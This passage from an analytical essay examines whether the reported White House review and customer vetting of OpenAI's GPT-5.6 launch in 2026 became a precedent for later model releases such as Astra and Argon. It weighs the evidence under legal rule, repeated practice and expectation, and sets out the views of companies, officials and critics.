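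Officials also seem to have kept vetting users after July. The withheld messages to AI companies about trusted partners continue until 17 September, when GPT-5.6 had been public for ten weeks and Astra had been out for two. The last message was therefore probably about another model, or a less restricted version of Astra or GPT-5.6. It could have been about Argon, which Google gave to its partners 13 days later, or one of Anthropic's restricted models.

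These messages weaken any claim that the customer checks for GPT-5.6 were a one-off. They do not show that officials imposed the later lists, because a company seeking the government's advice about a customer would have produced similar emails.

### Legal rule, repeated practice and expectation

In law, "precedent" usually means an earlier decision that later decision-makers must either follow or explain why they are not following. It can also mean a practice that people repeat without being required to or, more weakly, an expectation that companies consider when they plan.

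The reported clearance of GPT-5.6 did not create a legal rule, because it left no order, court ruling or written reasons that a later developer could cite or dispute. Altman told Axios that after he first testified to Congress in 2023, he had expected it to set up a "basic framework" for advanced AI. He said Congress had not done so because the technology moved quickly and was hard to regulate without slowing innovation.

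Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had legal power to evaluate models and demand access to them, including their source code. The Next Web pointed out that the Commission can use this power only on models already on the market, and only after insufficient documentation or an alert from a scientific panel. It therefore cannot use the power to stop a launch. US officials, by contrast, delayed the general launch of GPT-5.6 without a written power to do so.

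The evidence that later releases repeated the GPT-5.6 process is mixed, because parts of that process were already in use. Astra also went through government review before release, but OpenAI had already given officials early access to GPT-5.5. Astra and Argon also went first to a small group of security partners, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had before GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 therefore can't have set the precedent for either step. It may have made them more common, though the July incidents and the models' growing ability explain the later releases at least as well.

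The new element in June was a White House request to limit a launch that OpenAI wanted to open to everyone. No such request has come to light for Astra, although OpenAI rated it more dangerous than GPT-5.6. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that GPT-5.6 set a precedent for government holds, but it is weakened by the fact that OpenAI had delayed Astra and limited its cyber abilities before officials had any need to ask. A better test would be a highly capable model that its developer wanted to release immediately, with few restrictions, over officials' objections.

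The vetting of individual customers falls somewhere in between. It was new for OpenAI in June, and the messages about trusted partners suggest that it continued in some form until at least mid-September. If the names in those messages became public, this could become the best example of a practice that spread from GPT-5.6 to other models.

The evidence best supports the view that government review had become an expectation, at least at OpenAI. In July Altman was already talking about the "next time through". He was due to brief officials about five weeks before Astra's release, and OpenAI told the administration about the delay. His "of course" in September suggests he did not see skipping the review as a realistic choice.

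It is harder to say how much of this expectation came from GPT-5.6. OpenAI had started briefing officials about GPT-5.6 roughly a month before its limited preview, so it did not allow much more time for Astra. The August framework and the ban on Anthropic's models also gave companies reasons to involve the government early. OpenAI probably learned from GPT-5.6 that officials might ask to decide who could use a model, as well as to test it.

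The expectation is also vague, which limits how well companies can plan for it. Axios reported that in early August companies still did not know how to approach the government for a review, how long it would take, what officials hoped to learn or who would have access to their models.

### What companies and officials have said about GPT-5.6 as a model

OpenAI did not want the June arrangement repeated, and called it a "short-term step" in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Altman's praise for the review of Astra in September is consistent with this, because OpenAI had objected to the customer checks, not to government testing.

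No administration official is known to have cited GPT-5.6 as an example for later launches to follow. The official who spoke about Astra in August described the delay as OpenAI's choice, in line with the White House's denial in July. Given that position, the administration could hardly cite GPT-5.6 as a precedent without admitting that it had given some form of approval.

Critics described the GPT-5.6 case as a precedent. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described the request as part of a recent move by the government to control the launch of the best models. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress in August, said the administration was now "individually approving the release" of the latest models. He worried that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family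 had invested.

Nothing known about Astra's review resembles either example. Conner could reply that officials who find nothing to change in one review can still object in the next. Brockman's statement does not rebut this, because it covers only one model, which the government was content to see released, and gives no indication of what OpenAI would have done if officials had asked it to wait.
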